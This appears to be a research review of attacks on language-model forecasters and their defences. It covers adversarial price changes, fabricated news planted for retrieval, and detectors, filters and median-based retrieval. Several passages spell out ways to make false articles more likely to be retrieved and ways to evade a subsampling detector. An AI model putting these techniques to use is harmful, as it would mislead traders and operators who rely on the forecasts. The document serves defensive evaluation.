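| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 0.056 | 0.059 (+5%) | 0.077 (+38%) |
| TimeGPT | 0.256 | 0.329 (+29%) | 0.578 (+126%) |
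| iTransformer (not a language model) | 0.034 | 0.044 (+29%) | 0.049 (+44%) |
| TimesNet (not a language model) | 0.056 | 0.065 (+16%) | 0.062 (+11%) |

Targeted changes harmed every language model's forecasts more than random noise did. TimeGPT's error more than doubled, but even its forecasts on clean data had a larger error than any other model's forecasts under attack.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models are generally less robust than iTransformer and TimesNet. The exchange-rate results support this only weakly. iTransformer's squared error rose by 44%, more than Time-LLM's and about as much as Mistral's. Its average absolute error, which doesn't give large misses extra weight, rose by 18%, while the language models' rose by between 11% and 53%. iTransformer and TimesNet had also trained on the full training portion of the dataset, while LLMTime and TimeGPT had not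 trained on it at all, so familiarity with the data may explain some of the gap.

The damage also varied a lot between datasets. The attack raised GPT-4's error by 76% on Istanbul road traffic data, but raised TimeGPT's by less than 2%. On one of two datasets from electricity transformers, random noise raised Time-LLM's error slightly more than the targeted changes did. The results table gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

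### How small is a 2% change?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues chose 2% as a change subtle enough to escape detection, but they didn't test it against a detector. For a major currency, the attack moves each price by about three times a normal day's change. Annual volatility is typically around 10%, which implies a daily move of about 10% / √252, or 0.6%, given roughly 252 trading days in a year.

The altered series would look even stranger. If the ups and downs are random, about half of the pairs of neighbouring days are changed in opposite directions, and each of those pairs shows an artificial jump of about 4%. A 96-day history of a calm currency would contain some 47 such jumps, which anyone who plotted it would notice.

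Exchange rates are hard to predict, and a common, very simple benchmark is to forecast that the rate will stay where it is today. If rates wander randomly with a daily move of 0.63%, this forecast's squared error over the 48 days averages 0.63² × 24.5, or about 9.7 squared percentage points, where 24.5 is the average number of days ahead. Changing the last price by 2% adds 2² = 4 to that, an increase of 41%.

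That is close to the increases for Time-LLM, Mistral and iTransformer. Much of the measured damage may therefore occur because a good forecast depends on the latest price, not because of a weakness specific to language models. The calculation is rough, since the eight currencies have different volatilities, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues could have included this benchmark with very little extra work.

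By the same calculation, a change of 0.5% would raise the simple forecaster's error by less than 3%. More complex models can be more sensitive. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) had full access to a non-language model that forecasts S&P 500 shares, and steepened its predicted trend by about 30% using changes of at most 0.5% of the median price. An attacker who wants to make money would prefer a steeper trend to a forecast that resembles noise, because they couldn't tell from the noise whether the victim will buy or sell.

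### Who could alter the prices

An intruder in a firm's data feed can alter all 96 values if the firm downloads its whole price history again for every forecast. Storing past prices and downloading only the newest one limits the intruder to altering one value a day, with no way to revise earlier changes.

Most published attacks violate this constraint. A model with a 96-day input uses the same price in 96 successive forecasts, and an attack that starts afresh each day gives that price a different false value each time. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that these repeated changes are easy to detect, and develop an attack that chooses one false value for each date, taking into account all the forecasts that will use it. With full access to four non-language models and changes of up to 10% per value, the attack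 raised the average squared error on electricity transformer data by 11%. Older attacks, adapted to follow the same rule, raised it by between 1% and 6%.

Other attacks change fewer values. In *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, Liu and Jiang call it impractical to modify an entire series, as their earlier attack did, and limit the number of dates they alter. *INTARG*, by Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), considers an attacker who works on live data with limited storage and alters values only when the model's confidence is high and the expected error is largest. This attack changed fewer than 10% of the time steps and increased the error by a factor of up to 2.42.

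An attacker can also change a price without breaking into anything, by trading. A few purchases just before the close can lift the closing price of a thinly traded share by several percent. This costs money, is illegal in most markets, and affects only the most recent price. It would hardly work on a major currency, where the volume of trading is enormous. (A trading agent may also receive technical indicators as text, which someone could falsify without touching the prices.)

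Faulty data from a vendor are probably much more common than any of these attacks. A price can get stuck, lose a decimal place or miss an adjustment after a share split. The random-noise column in the table is only a loose guide to their effect, because these faults are often far larger than 2% and can last for days.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and GPT-2 are now old, and no published test appears to have repeated the attack on the general language models of 2026. Newer models may continue a series more sensibly, or may detect an odd price history if the prompt asks them to check, but neither has been established.

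There is more evidence on models trained on time series from the start. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them, including Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, on eight non-financial datasets. An attacker with full access to TimesFM increased its error by 15 to 49 times the original error, depending on the dataset, and one who could only query the model increased it by one to four times. The query-only attack increased the error of UniTS, another of the six, by at most 23%.

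The changes in these tests were often large, with limits ranging from a quarter of the input's variance to all of it, so the results are weak evidence about subtle changes. The most recent values had the most influence on the forecast, so checking the last few prices is more useful than checking older ones. Longer inputs made forecasts more accurate on clean data but more vulnerable to altered values. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the input from 128 to 512 values and altered half of them, the error grew more than sevenfold.

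### A detector that compares shortened inputs

Earlier attacks on stock series targeted small networks, and Zeng and colleagues note in their survey that this work does not yet include effective detection or defence. Liu, Jiang and colleagues suggest filtering the data before the forecast but leave testing to future work. In December 2025, Ma, Sun and colleagues published *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, which presents what they describe as the first countermeasure for language models and related models that forecast time series.

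One detector leaves some values out of the price series, which is possible because these models accept inputs of different lengths. An attacker designs the changes for the full series, so they may stop working together when values are missing, while a genuine trend should still be visible.

In one test with TimeGPT, the detector split an input of 480 hourly values into two series, one with the odd-numbered values and one with the even-numbered ones. TimeGPT made a forecast from each. The detector then calculated the correlation between the two forecasts, which is 1 if they rise and fall in step. Ma and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only clean inputs. They ran 66 of them and chose 0.915 because only one had a correlation below it. On new data, the detector wrongly flagged one of 66 clean inputs and missed two of 66 attacks.

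The next table gives the range of results in the main tests, which used three energy datasets, and in a small additional test on the exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars.

| Model and data | Clean inputs wrongly flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT, energy | 0% to 5.2% | 0% to 7.3% |
| Time-LLM, energy | 1.0% to 7.2% | 0.9% to 8.7% |
| TimesFM, energy | 0% to 3.9% | 0% to 1.9% |
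| Time-LLM, exchange rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Electricity use follows a daily cycle, which remains visible when every second hour is missing. Exchange rates have no such cycle, so good results on energy data may not carry over to them. The exchange-rate test is encouraging but too small to be conclusive. The detector made four errors of each kind on the 139 inputs left after the threshold was set. The full set of 239 inputs, each covering 168 days, came from 27 years of data, so the inputs must overlap heavily and are far from independent.

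The attack in that test was also much stronger than the one in the earlier table. It raised Time-LLM's squared error more than sevenfold, from 0.030 to 0.228, compared with a 38% increase in the experiment by Liu, Jiang and colleagues. The settings differed, but a change that raises the error this much should be easier to detect. It is still unknown how often the detector would catch a 2% change to an exchange rate.

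A false-positive rate of 2.9% could be a nuisance. A firm that forecasts 500 series a day would get about 15 false alarms daily. If one series were attacked on one day in a year, the detector would raise about seven false alarms on that series over the other trading days, so most of its alarms would be wrong. The computing cost is a smaller problem, since each check takes two to four extra forecasts and Ma and colleagues paid about one cent per forecast through their TimeGPT subscription.

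Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily evade the detector, because the operator can choose at random which values to leave out. When they tested an attack that alters only 40% of the values, the detector missed 1% of the altered inputs. But that attack wasn't designed to fool the detector. An attacker who knew the method could raise the last 20 prices gradually. This would push the forecasts from the odd and even values in the same direction, so they would agree and both be wrong. A vendor's error that shifts a whole stretch of prices could go undetected for the same reason.

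### Checks on the prices themselves

Ordinary data checks don't depend on how the model reacts, and they would probably catch the 2% attack more reliably than the detector. The simplest check is to keep a copy of each day's download and compare it with the next one. Past prices rarely change, except after a share split or an official correction. If an attack raises and lowers prices in a new pattern each day, about half of the prices that appear in both downloads will differ by around 4%.

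Comparing prices from two vendors protects against faults and against an intruder in one feed. Small differences are normal, particularly for currencies, because vendors may record the daily rate at different hours. An operator would have to allow for differences of perhaps half a percent, but a 2% change would still be clearly visible. The comparison fails if both vendors buy their data from the same source.

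A limit on daily jumps needs no second source. With a typical daily move of 0.6%, a limit of 3% would rarely stop a genuine price for a major currency, while the attack would exceed it dozens of times in one 96-day history. But the genuine prices it stops can be the most important ones. On 24 June 2016, after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, the pound fell by about 8% against the dollar. A program that discarded this price as an error would have kept forecasting from an outdated rate. It is safer to pause the forecast until a person checks the price, or to accept the jump if a second vendor confirms it.

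A firm can check its closing share prices against the exchange's own records. Currencies trade mostly between banks and have no central exchange, but some central banks publish daily reference rates that can be used in a similar way. These comparisons don't help when someone has moved the price by trading, because every source will correctly report the manipulated price. Trading volume is more informative in that case. A forecaster could ignore closing prices based on only a few trades, or use an average over the whole day, which is more expensive to manipulate.

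None of the studies above measured how often such checks raise false alarms. An operator can find out by running the checks on several years of its own stored prices and counting how many genuine prices they block.

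## A fabricated article in the news archive

An attacker who wants to alter a headline or a price history has to get into a web page, a news feed or a price feed. With a retrieval-based forecaster, it is easier to publish a news story about something that never happened and let the system's own search bring it in. Zhang and Stadie tested how well this works for an attacker who knows the forecasting question and can publish, but has no other access. The attacker doesn't know which model will answer, can't see its searches and never learns whether the article worked. The article contains only false news, with no hidden instructions to the model.

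Developers could remove this risk by switching off search, but their systems would forecast worse. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured the difference with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Their questions came from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. On the 76 from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, a language model scored 0.116 without search and 0.085 when it could choose its own searches and follow up on the results.

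Search is also part of the strongest systems in use. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), entries from Cassi AI and xAI are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Both companies' systems search for news. (The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so it relies on extrapolation.)

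### The questions and the false stories

Zhang and Stadie collected real news from the two weeks before each of nine dates in 2026 and saved it in fixed archives of about 2,900 to 4,500 passages. They used four archives for 183 questions about stocks, such as Disney's return over the next five days or the gap between two companies' returns. They used the other five for 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases, taken from ForecastBench and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The attacker argued for the side with the lower market odds, unless the odds were close to even.

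Language models other than the five being tested wrote one article for each question. For a stock question, the article could describe an invented event but not give a share price or a forecast. The Disney article, for example, reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had unexpectedly fined the company $2.5 billion over its streaming bundles. Articles for market questions could also contain figures and comments from invented sources, but not the answer to the question.

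Zhang and Stadie searched the web for real reports of the stock events and had a person review every article. They also showed each stock article to a separate model and kept it only if it moved that model's forecast in the intended direction. This screening probably raised the success rates somewhat, though a real attacker could screen drafts the same way.

### When the model receives the article

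Zhang and Stadie measured the article's effect without the search by placing it above four genuine passages and comparing the new forecast with the clean one. The reversal rate was 82% on stock questions and 74% on market questions. Across models, it ranged from 75% (Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash) to 97% (Grok 4.20) on stock questions, and from 73% to 77% on market questions. The rate on market questions varied more by subject than by model. It was 88% for politics, 83% for economic releases and 51% for sports.

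Some of these forecasts would have changed sides anyway. As described earlier, 17% of the opposed stock forecasts did so when re-run without the false article. For market questions, the figure was about 5% in runs where the search had not found the article.

The stock baseline is high because many clean forecasts are close to zero. A forecast that moves from +0.1% to −0.1% counts as a reversal, though hardly anyone would trade on either number. Zhang and Stadie also looked at 83 stock questions on which the clean forecast opposed the article and was large enough to act on. For a single share, the threshold was 0.5 percentage points over one day and 1.5 points over five days. One article still reversed 76% of these forecasts, so the main result doesn't depend on forecasts near zero.

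Adding any new article might disturb a forecast, so Zhang and Stadie repeated the test with genuine articles that the system had not retrieved. They counted how often the decision changed between "up", "down" and "too small to act on". A fabricated article changed 64% of the decisions on stocks, compared with 22% for a genuine one. The fabricated article moved the median forecast by 1.0 percentage point, five times as far as the genuine one.

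Zhang and Stadie conclude that adding a document, whatever it says, accounts for about a third of the effect. It may account for less, because in another of their tests simply rerunning a single-search system changed 18% of decisions, almost as many as adding a genuine article did. The comparison also doesn't show that models respond more to false news than to true news, because the attacker's articles reported dramatic events chosen to affect the question, while the genuine ones were whatever the archive happened to contain. A true report of a $2.5 billion fine would presumably have changed the Disney forecast just as much.

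This raises the question of whether the models made a mistake at all. If Disney really had been fined, a lower forecast would have been sensible, and a model can't check events from after its training. But the prompt warned that the evidence might be unreliable and told the model to weigh it critically, and the models rarely did. In 95% of the single-search forecasts, the written explanation gave the invented event as a reason, and only 6% expressed any doubt about it. (Another language model classified the explanations, and one of the researchers checked a sample.)

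The models could have done better than this. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Real forecasters don't get that hint, and without it the same models also flagged nearly half of the genuine passages as fabricated.

### How often a system finds the article

In a separate measurement, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let each system search as usual. Four of the five single-search systems retrieved it in 2% to 4% of runs on the stock questions. The fifth retrieved it in 15% of runs on all 183 questions, and in 17% on the 60 questions used for the comparison with larger systems. This system combines a keyword search with a search for passages of similar meaning, then uses a second model to rank the top results by how well they match the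 question, so an article about exactly the right company and event ranks well.

The larger systems were rebuilt versions of two forecasters in commercial use. One was the AIA Forecaster described earlier, with its ten agents (copies of the model) and supervising model. The other was based on xAI's entry to ForecastBench. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe it as a minimal design in which the model receives the question and some search tools and makes eight forecasts, which the system averages. On the same 60 stock questions, the rebuilt AIA Forecaster retrieved the article in 88% of runs and the rebuilt xAI system in 90%.

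The difference comes from the number and variety of searches. Ten agents with up to six searches each can make 60 searches on one question. Some will be about Disney's earnings, others about its competitors or its legal troubles, and the article has to match only one search.

An attacker can get a similar advantage against a single search by varying the articles. Adding seven paraphrases of the same story raised the retrieval rate only from 21% to 28%, because the copies mostly competed with one another. When Zhang and Stadie told the story in four ways, as news about earnings, competitors, price movements and the wider economy, the rate rose from 25% to 59%.

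Genuine news can also keep a search from finding the false article. On nineteen market questions about whether a price would be above a certain level on a certain date, the single-search system found the article in only 5% of runs, because the archive contained many genuine price reports that ranked higher. When the article did reach the model, though, it reversed 88% of the forecasts it contradicted.

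### From retrieval to a changed forecast

The next table compares reversal rates when the model was given the article directly and when the system searched on its own. The second figure in each cell includes runs where the system never found the article. The stock figures come from subsets of 100 and 60 questions.

| Questions | Single search: placed / own search | AIA Forecaster, rebuilt: placed / own search | xAI system, rebuilt: placed / own search |
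|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 80% / 33% | 54% / 33% | 93% / 41% |
| Politics | 88% / 31% | 63% / 63% | 77% / 74% |
| Economic releases | 83% / 30% | 62% / 46% | 69% / 57% |
| Sports | 51% / 16% | 31% / 22% | 33% / 26% |

For a single search, the drop is mostly arithmetic. If e is the share of runs that retrieve the article, r the reversal rate in those runs and b the rate in all the others, then:

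overall reversal rate = e × r + (1 − e) × b

For stocks, e was 17%, and Zhang and Stadie give 76% for r and 20% for b. The formula gives 0.17 × 0.76 + 0.83 × 0.20, or about 30%, close to the 33% in the table. More than half of that 30% is chance, because about 17 points come from runs in which the model never received the article. The rate would be 20% without any attack, so publishing one article adds only about 10 points.

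The rebuilt systems nearly always retrieve the article, so their stock figures need a different explanation, which is partly dilution. An agent in these systems works from about 22 passages rather than five, so the article makes up a smaller share of what it receives. Even with the article placed in its first search result, an AIA agent changed its decision in 39% of cases, compared with 60% for the single-search system. Averaging the ten agents lowered this only slightly, to 34%.

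The retrieval rate also overstates how much of the system the article reaches, because a run counts even if only one agent finds it. Suppose all ten agents forecast a rise of 1%, then one finds the article and switches to a fall of 2%. The average forecast drops only to 0.7%, and four agents would have to switch before it turned negative. By contrast, when Zhang and Stadie placed the article themselves, every agent received it.

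On political questions, however, reversal rates hardly fell when the systems searched for themselves. Both rebuilt systems retrieved the article in at least 97% of runs. Perhaps most searches on a narrow political question lead to the same few stories, so nearly every agent finds the false one, but Zhang and Stadie don't report how many agents found it.

The xAI system looks much easier to mislead on stocks than the AIA Forecaster, mainly because the two run different models. The table's figures are for the xAI design running Grok 4.20 and the AIA design running three other models. When Zhang and Stadie put Grok 4.20 into the AIA design, its reversal rate with the fabricated article in the archive rose from 54% to 96%. With the three other models, the xAI design's rate was 60%. A buyer comparing such products therefore needs to know which model each one runs as well as how many agents it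 uses.

Only the AIA supervisor regularly noted weak sourcing. In 29% of attacked runs, its explanation mentioned that the event appeared in a single report or was missing from other coverage. This had little effect because the supervisor's confidence was rarely high enough to override the average. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the false article.

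On the Disney question, seven of the rebuilt xAI system's eight forecasts predicted a rise without the false article, and the average was +1.4%. After Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive, the system found it on its own. Seven of the eight forecasts then predicted a fall, and the average was −2.4%.

### More articles and smaller models

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave their attacker the same powers but used a far larger archive and much smaller models. They took 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known. For each forecast, they searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles, limited to those a web crawler had collected in the previous 60 days. Their three forecasters ran on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card. Each forecaster made several searches, rated the results for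 relevance, summarised the best ones and took the median of five forecasts.

One false article reversed 56% of the opposed forecasts. Three articles reversed 70%, five 74% and ten 89%. These results come from the forecaster's own search, so they are comparable to the second figure in each cell of the table above, and they are higher than most of those figures.

Even without false articles, about 12% of forecasts changed sides on a re-run. Lu and Zhang also tested adding five balanced articles on the topic, and these alone moved 30% of the "no" forecasts to "yes". The small models tended to raise their probabilities whenever they received more material, whatever it contained. Subtracting this effect leaves about 44 points of the 74% attributable to the five false articles.

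Lu and Zhang's search found 84% of the false articles, even though the archive held far more genuine news than Zhang and Stadie's. A large archive alone therefore does not prevent a search from finding a false article. Several differences between the studies probably contributed to the result. Lu and Zhang's forecaster made six searches and considered the top 20 results of each, while Zhang and Stadie's systems searched once and kept five passages. Lu and Zhang's false articles also followed the wording of the question more closely.

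The number of articles mattered much more in Lu and Zhang's test than in Zhang and Stadie's, which used paraphrases. Lu and Zhang wrote their articles in eight styles, including breaking news, analysis and a round-up of experts, and the forecaster could keep up to ten articles. The difference between the two results fits the finding that variety helps an attacker more than repetition.

The claimed publisher made almost no difference. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the most common outlets in the archive, and the average probability moved by 0.21 to 0.22 with each type of label. The attacker therefore did not need to impersonate Reuters, and the publisher's name did not help the forecasters.

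One of the three forecasters was told to treat single-source reports sceptically and kept only the most relevant articles. Its clean forecasts were better, but five false articles shifted its forecasts further than those of the same model without these precautions (0.22 against 0.18, after subtracting the effect of the balanced articles). Lu and Zhang attribute this to the stricter selection. False articles scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for relevance and genuine ones 3.4, so the higher relevance threshold removed mostly genuine news. The instructions also changed, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

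These forecasters were also poor to begin with. The best of them had a Brier score of 0.184 with search, while giving every question a 15% chance, the share that turned out "yes", would have scored a better 0.127. Some of the false articles were also crude. Five of them raised one forecaster's probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. One announced that Tether had filed for bankruptcy, which comes close to stating the answer, and quoted an analyst named Jane Doe at "XYZ Investment Bank". Larger models might have discounted an article with such obvious placeholder names, but Zhang and Stadie's results give little reason to expect that they would discount a more convincing one.

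### Harm that average accuracy hides

An attack can change many forecasts without changing their average accuracy, as in the earlier example with ten shares. Zhang and Stadie compared the stock forecasts with the shares' later performance, using the runs in which they had placed the article themselves.

| Stock questions | Direction accuracy, clean | Direction accuracy, with the article |
|---|---|---|
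| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| 87 where the article's direction was wrong | 50% | 15% |
| 96 where the article's direction was right | 46% | 86% |

Since the attacker was guessing, the article pointed the right way on only 96 of 183 questions, or 52%. The attacked forecasts were also right 52% of the time, because most of them copied the attacker's guess. An operator who monitored only average accuracy would have seen a slight improvement, well within the range of chance. The split in the lower rows would reveal the problem, but only someone who knew which articles were false could calculate it.

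This result depends on the clean forecasts for these stock questions being no better than a coin toss. If a forecaster were right 60% of the time and an attacker replaced its forecasts with random guesses, its accuracy would fall to about 50%, and the operator would notice after a few hundred forecasts. Even when accuracy doesn't fall, the attack does harm because an outsider controls the forecast and can trade ahead of whoever relies on it.

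In Lu and Zhang's test, average scores did reveal some attacks. When the five articles argued against the clean forecast, the more careful forecaster's Brier score rose from 0.18 to 0.37. But the effect depended on which answer the attacker promoted. Because most questions turned out "no", five articles arguing for "yes" raised another forecaster's score from 0.25 to 0.45, while five arguing for "no" lowered it to 0.22, which is better than its score without an attack.

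A real attacker would probably target one share on one day rather than every question, so the average over hundreds of forecasts would barely change, however skilled the forecaster is.

### Two articles that contradict each other

An attacker might also want to make a forecast useless without pushing it in a particular direction. Zhang and Stadie expected two fabricated articles with opposite messages to make the model cautious. They tested this on 41 stock questions, placing the articles first and second among the five passages.

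Forecasts were larger when the archive contained two contradictory false articles. The share too small to act on fell from 68% without false articles to 31%, about the same as with one false article, and the median forecast nearly doubled. The forecasts matched the direction of the attacker's original article in 44% of cases, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone.

In one example, the model's clean forecast for the chip maker Texas Instruments was a rise of 0.6% over five days. One false article reported an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple, and the other reported a $2.3 billion government lawsuit over price fixing. The model forecast a rise of 4.0% when the deal article came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit article did. Such large swings from order alone were not typical, since the top position made a difference of only about nine percentage points across all 41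 questions.

Of the 614 explanations written with both articles present, 83% mentioned the contradiction between them, but none hedged on the direction. The prompt's instruction never to refuse a numeric answer may partly explain this. But the model could still have answered "flat" or given a number near zero, which would be the natural forecast for someone who thought a large rise and a large fall were about equally likely.

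In the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, some agents followed one article and some the other, so their forecasts partly cancelled out. As a result, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, still below the 76% without false articles. A small average could mislead an operator, because it can occur even when the agents strongly disagree. Showing the spread of the ten forecasts next to their average would reveal the disagreement without running any more agents.

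A related experiment did let models decline to forecast. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked them whether an asset's price would rise over the following days or weeks, which is close to unpredictable. The models gave a forecast in 24.5% of cases without a panel of market indicators, 37.6% with a panel of genuine indicators, and 36.8% when every figure in the panel was invented. So material that looks informative can make a model more willing to forecast even if it contains no information. However, four of the twelve models never gave a forecast with any panel.

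### Forecasts for a week and for a month

The attack is weaker at longer forecast horizons. Zhang and Stadie gave models the article directly and asked them ForecastBench's questions about 37 shares at horizons of 7 and 30 days. At the longer horizon, the reversal rate fell from 72% to 54% for the single-search systems, from 53% to 38% for the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, and from 95% to 39% for the rebuilt xAI system.

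The size of the drop is uncertain because the test covered only 37 shares, but Lu and Zhang's results are consistent with it. Their attack was weakest on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which had longer horizons and more detailed rules for deciding the answer. A plausible reason for the drop is that one piece of news matters less to a share price over a month because other events add up. Short-term forecasts are also the ones traders act on fastest, which leaves the least time for a denial to appear.

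### What a live test would add

Neither experiment attacked a system in use. Zhang and Stadie decided against a live test because it would have meant planting false financial news on the open web. They measured their 88% and 90% retrieval rates on copies of two published designs searching a few thousand passages.

A fabricated article could be harder or easier to get into the original systems than into the rebuilt versions. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster does not include the original's news sources, although Stadie co-wrote both papers on the system. Alur and colleagues describe those sources as high-quality, and the sources may exclude the little-known sites where an attacker could most easily publish. xAI's system can also search posts on the social network X, where almost anyone can publish. Those posts might repeat a false story or debunk it.

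A live search would also take time to find the article, and might rank an unknown site low or never index it. The frozen archives can't include a denial published after the false article. The Disney article had the same date as the forecast. In reality, Disney or the regulator would probably deny such a large fine within hours, and a system that ran the question again that evening might find the denial. The later price movements used to measure accuracy come from a market in which nobody had seen the false article. If it had really been published, the shares might have fallen for a while, making the manipulated forecast look correct.

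An operator can estimate part of the risk without publishing anything false. Paid press-release wires carry thousands of genuine announcements from small companies. The operator could select some on the day they appear, ask the system about those companies, and record how often and how quickly its searches return the announcements. That would show how easily a new item from such a source gets into the system's evidence. The operator could then insert a fabricated article into the search results on its own computers, where no other trader would see it, and measure how the forecast changes.

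## Checking news before the model uses it

An operator can check news passages after the search returns them and before the model uses them to make a forecast. The operator can assess the text itself, limit how many forecasts can use the same article, look for a second independent report, or establish who published the item. Zhang and Stadie tested the first two checks on their stock questions. They also ran both without any false article, which matters because a check's drawbacks apply every day, while attacks may be rare.

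### A model that judges each passage

Products such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails screen retrieved text for hidden instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant material. Zhang and Stadie applied the same mechanism to false news. The forecasting model first receives each of the five retrieved passages separately, together with the date, and classifies it as fabricated or not. The system deletes the passages classified as fabricated, and the same model then forecasts from the rest. In 5% of cases no passages remained, and the model forecast from the question alone.

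This filter lowered the reversal rate from 74% to 23%. Most of the remaining reversals are probably due to chance, since about 20% of opposed forecasts reverse anyway. The filter deleted 99.7% of the fabricated articles, but also 34% of the genuine passages.

In the earlier test of single passages, the four models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages and 46% of the genuine ones overall, but their individual results differed widely. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 92% of the fabricated passages and 20% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all the fabricated passages but also 68% of the genuine ones.

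The share of flagged articles that are actually false depends on how common false articles are. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 articles, of which 100 are false. At those rates, the models would flag 98 of the false articles and 46% of the 9,900 genuine ones, or 4,554. Only about 2% of the 4,652 flagged articles would be false, so a reviewer would have to read about 47 of them, on average, to find one.

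Far fewer of the articles that pass are fake, only two of 5,348. A filter like this is therefore useless for identifying fakes, but it could still protect a forecaster that can do without nearly half its news. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 46% to about 1% for half of the flagged articles to be fake.

On days without an attack, the filter changed 27% of decisions. A plain re-run changes 18%, so the filter accounts for roughly nine points. Many forecasts became too small to act on. Of the clean forecasts that had been large enough, only 37% stayed large enough and kept their direction. Zhang and Stadie give no matching figure for a plain re-run, which would also have lost some of them. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but it had little room to fall because clean forecasts on these questions were about as accurate as a coin toss.

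An attack adapted to the filter got past it in about two thirds of cases, and the filter then made no difference to the reversal rate. But that rate was only 32%, so the filter still forced the attacker to use a weaker attack.

### What the text alone can reveal

Wang and Saxena argue that no detector can solve this problem from the text alone. A false report that a chief executive was arrested overnight can match a true one word for word, so a detector that receives only the text must flag both or neither. The more closely false reports resemble true ones, the more genuine news the detector has to flag to catch them.

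*Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, a 2026 paper, presents two paragraphs about the hotel company Hilton that differ only in how far its shares had risen since the last earnings report, 11.2% in one and 0.6% in the other. The paper describes telling true from false without the original as "fundamentally intractable", but a program with access to share prices could quickly check which figure is correct.

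*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on such alterations. GPT-4.1 changed a figure, a direction, a cause or the strength of an opinion in paragraphs of financial news from Yahoo Finance, and experts checked the results. Given one paragraph and asked whether it was true, the best model was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Showing the models worked examples raised the best result to 56.7%. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 97% when the models received the original alongside the altered version, but this was a different task, because the models were told that one paragraph had been altered and only had to name the type of change.

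Models are clearly better at spotting wholly invented events, which Zhang and Stadie's judges flagged about twice as often as genuine passages. Wang and Saxena's argument therefore describes a limit that a careful forger can approach, but current detectors can still do better than chance against less careful ones. The argument also applies only to detectors that judge one item by its text, not to checks that use prices, other reports or proof of who published the item.

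### Scoring detectors at the same false-positive rate

A detector can catch every fake by flagging everything, so a detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. Wang and Saxena want developers to report how often attacks still succeed at a fixed false-positive rate on realistic news, and to show how both figures change as the detector becomes stricter. Such reporting would help compare GLM-5.3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, since one misses more fakes and the other discards more genuine news. Their yes-or-no answers don't show which would be better at an equal false-positive rate. If they gave scores instead, an operator could set each one to flag 5% of genuine articles and compare how many fakes they caught.

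Lu and Zhang did this with a filter that rejects text whose wording is too predictable, as machine-written prose often is. When set to flag 5% of genuine news, it removed all the fabricated articles with one scoring model and 92% with another. If one article in a hundred is fabricated, about 17% of the articles flagged using the first model would be fabricated, compared with 2% for Zhang and Stadie's judges. But the filter caught only 31% of the articles in an adapted attack, and the rest still reversed 67% of the opposed forecasts. The filter might also reject genuine news that publishers write with language models.

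The false-positive rate also depends on which genuine news is used in the test. Zhang and Stadie's judge deleted 34% of the passages that the search returned, but 47% of the genuine articles they added for comparison. A detector could have a much lower false-positive rate when tested on routine market reports than on news of a real arrest or fine.

Wang and Saxena define a false positive as a run without an attack in which the defence wrongly blocks or distorts the decision, so their false-positive rate isn't directly comparable with one that counts articles. For comparison, their unprotected agent has an attack success rate of 61.7% and no false positives. A group of analyst models reporting to an aggregator has an attack success rate of 9.5% and a false-positive rate of about zero.

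The paper then presents a text filter as an improvement on the aggregator. The filter halves attack success with at most 5% false positives, but by the paper's own figures it would be worse than the aggregator on both measures. The aggregator's false positive rate of "about zero" is based on only eight decisions without an attack, and zero errors in eight is compatible with a true rate as high as 30%.

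### Separate searches and a median

Partitioned retrieval limits how many forecasts a false article can influence, without trying to identify the article. Zhang and Stadie based their version on RobustRAG, an earlier defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved text. They split the archive into eight parts, assigning each passage effectively at random by a calculation on its identifier. Each of eight runs retrieves five passages from a different part and makes a forecast. The system reports the median of the eight forecasts, which is halfway between the fourth and fifth when they are sorted by size.

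Suppose the eight clean forecasts for a share are rises of 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 1.6%, and any run that finds a false article forecasts a fall of 8% instead. The table assumes the worst case, in which the runs with the highest forecasts find the article first.

| Runs that use the false article | Median forecast | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| 1 | +0.7% | −0.3% |
| 2 | +0.5% | −1.5% |
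| 3 | +0.3% | −2.6% |
| 4 | −3.9% | −3.8% |
| 5 | −8.0% | −4.9% |

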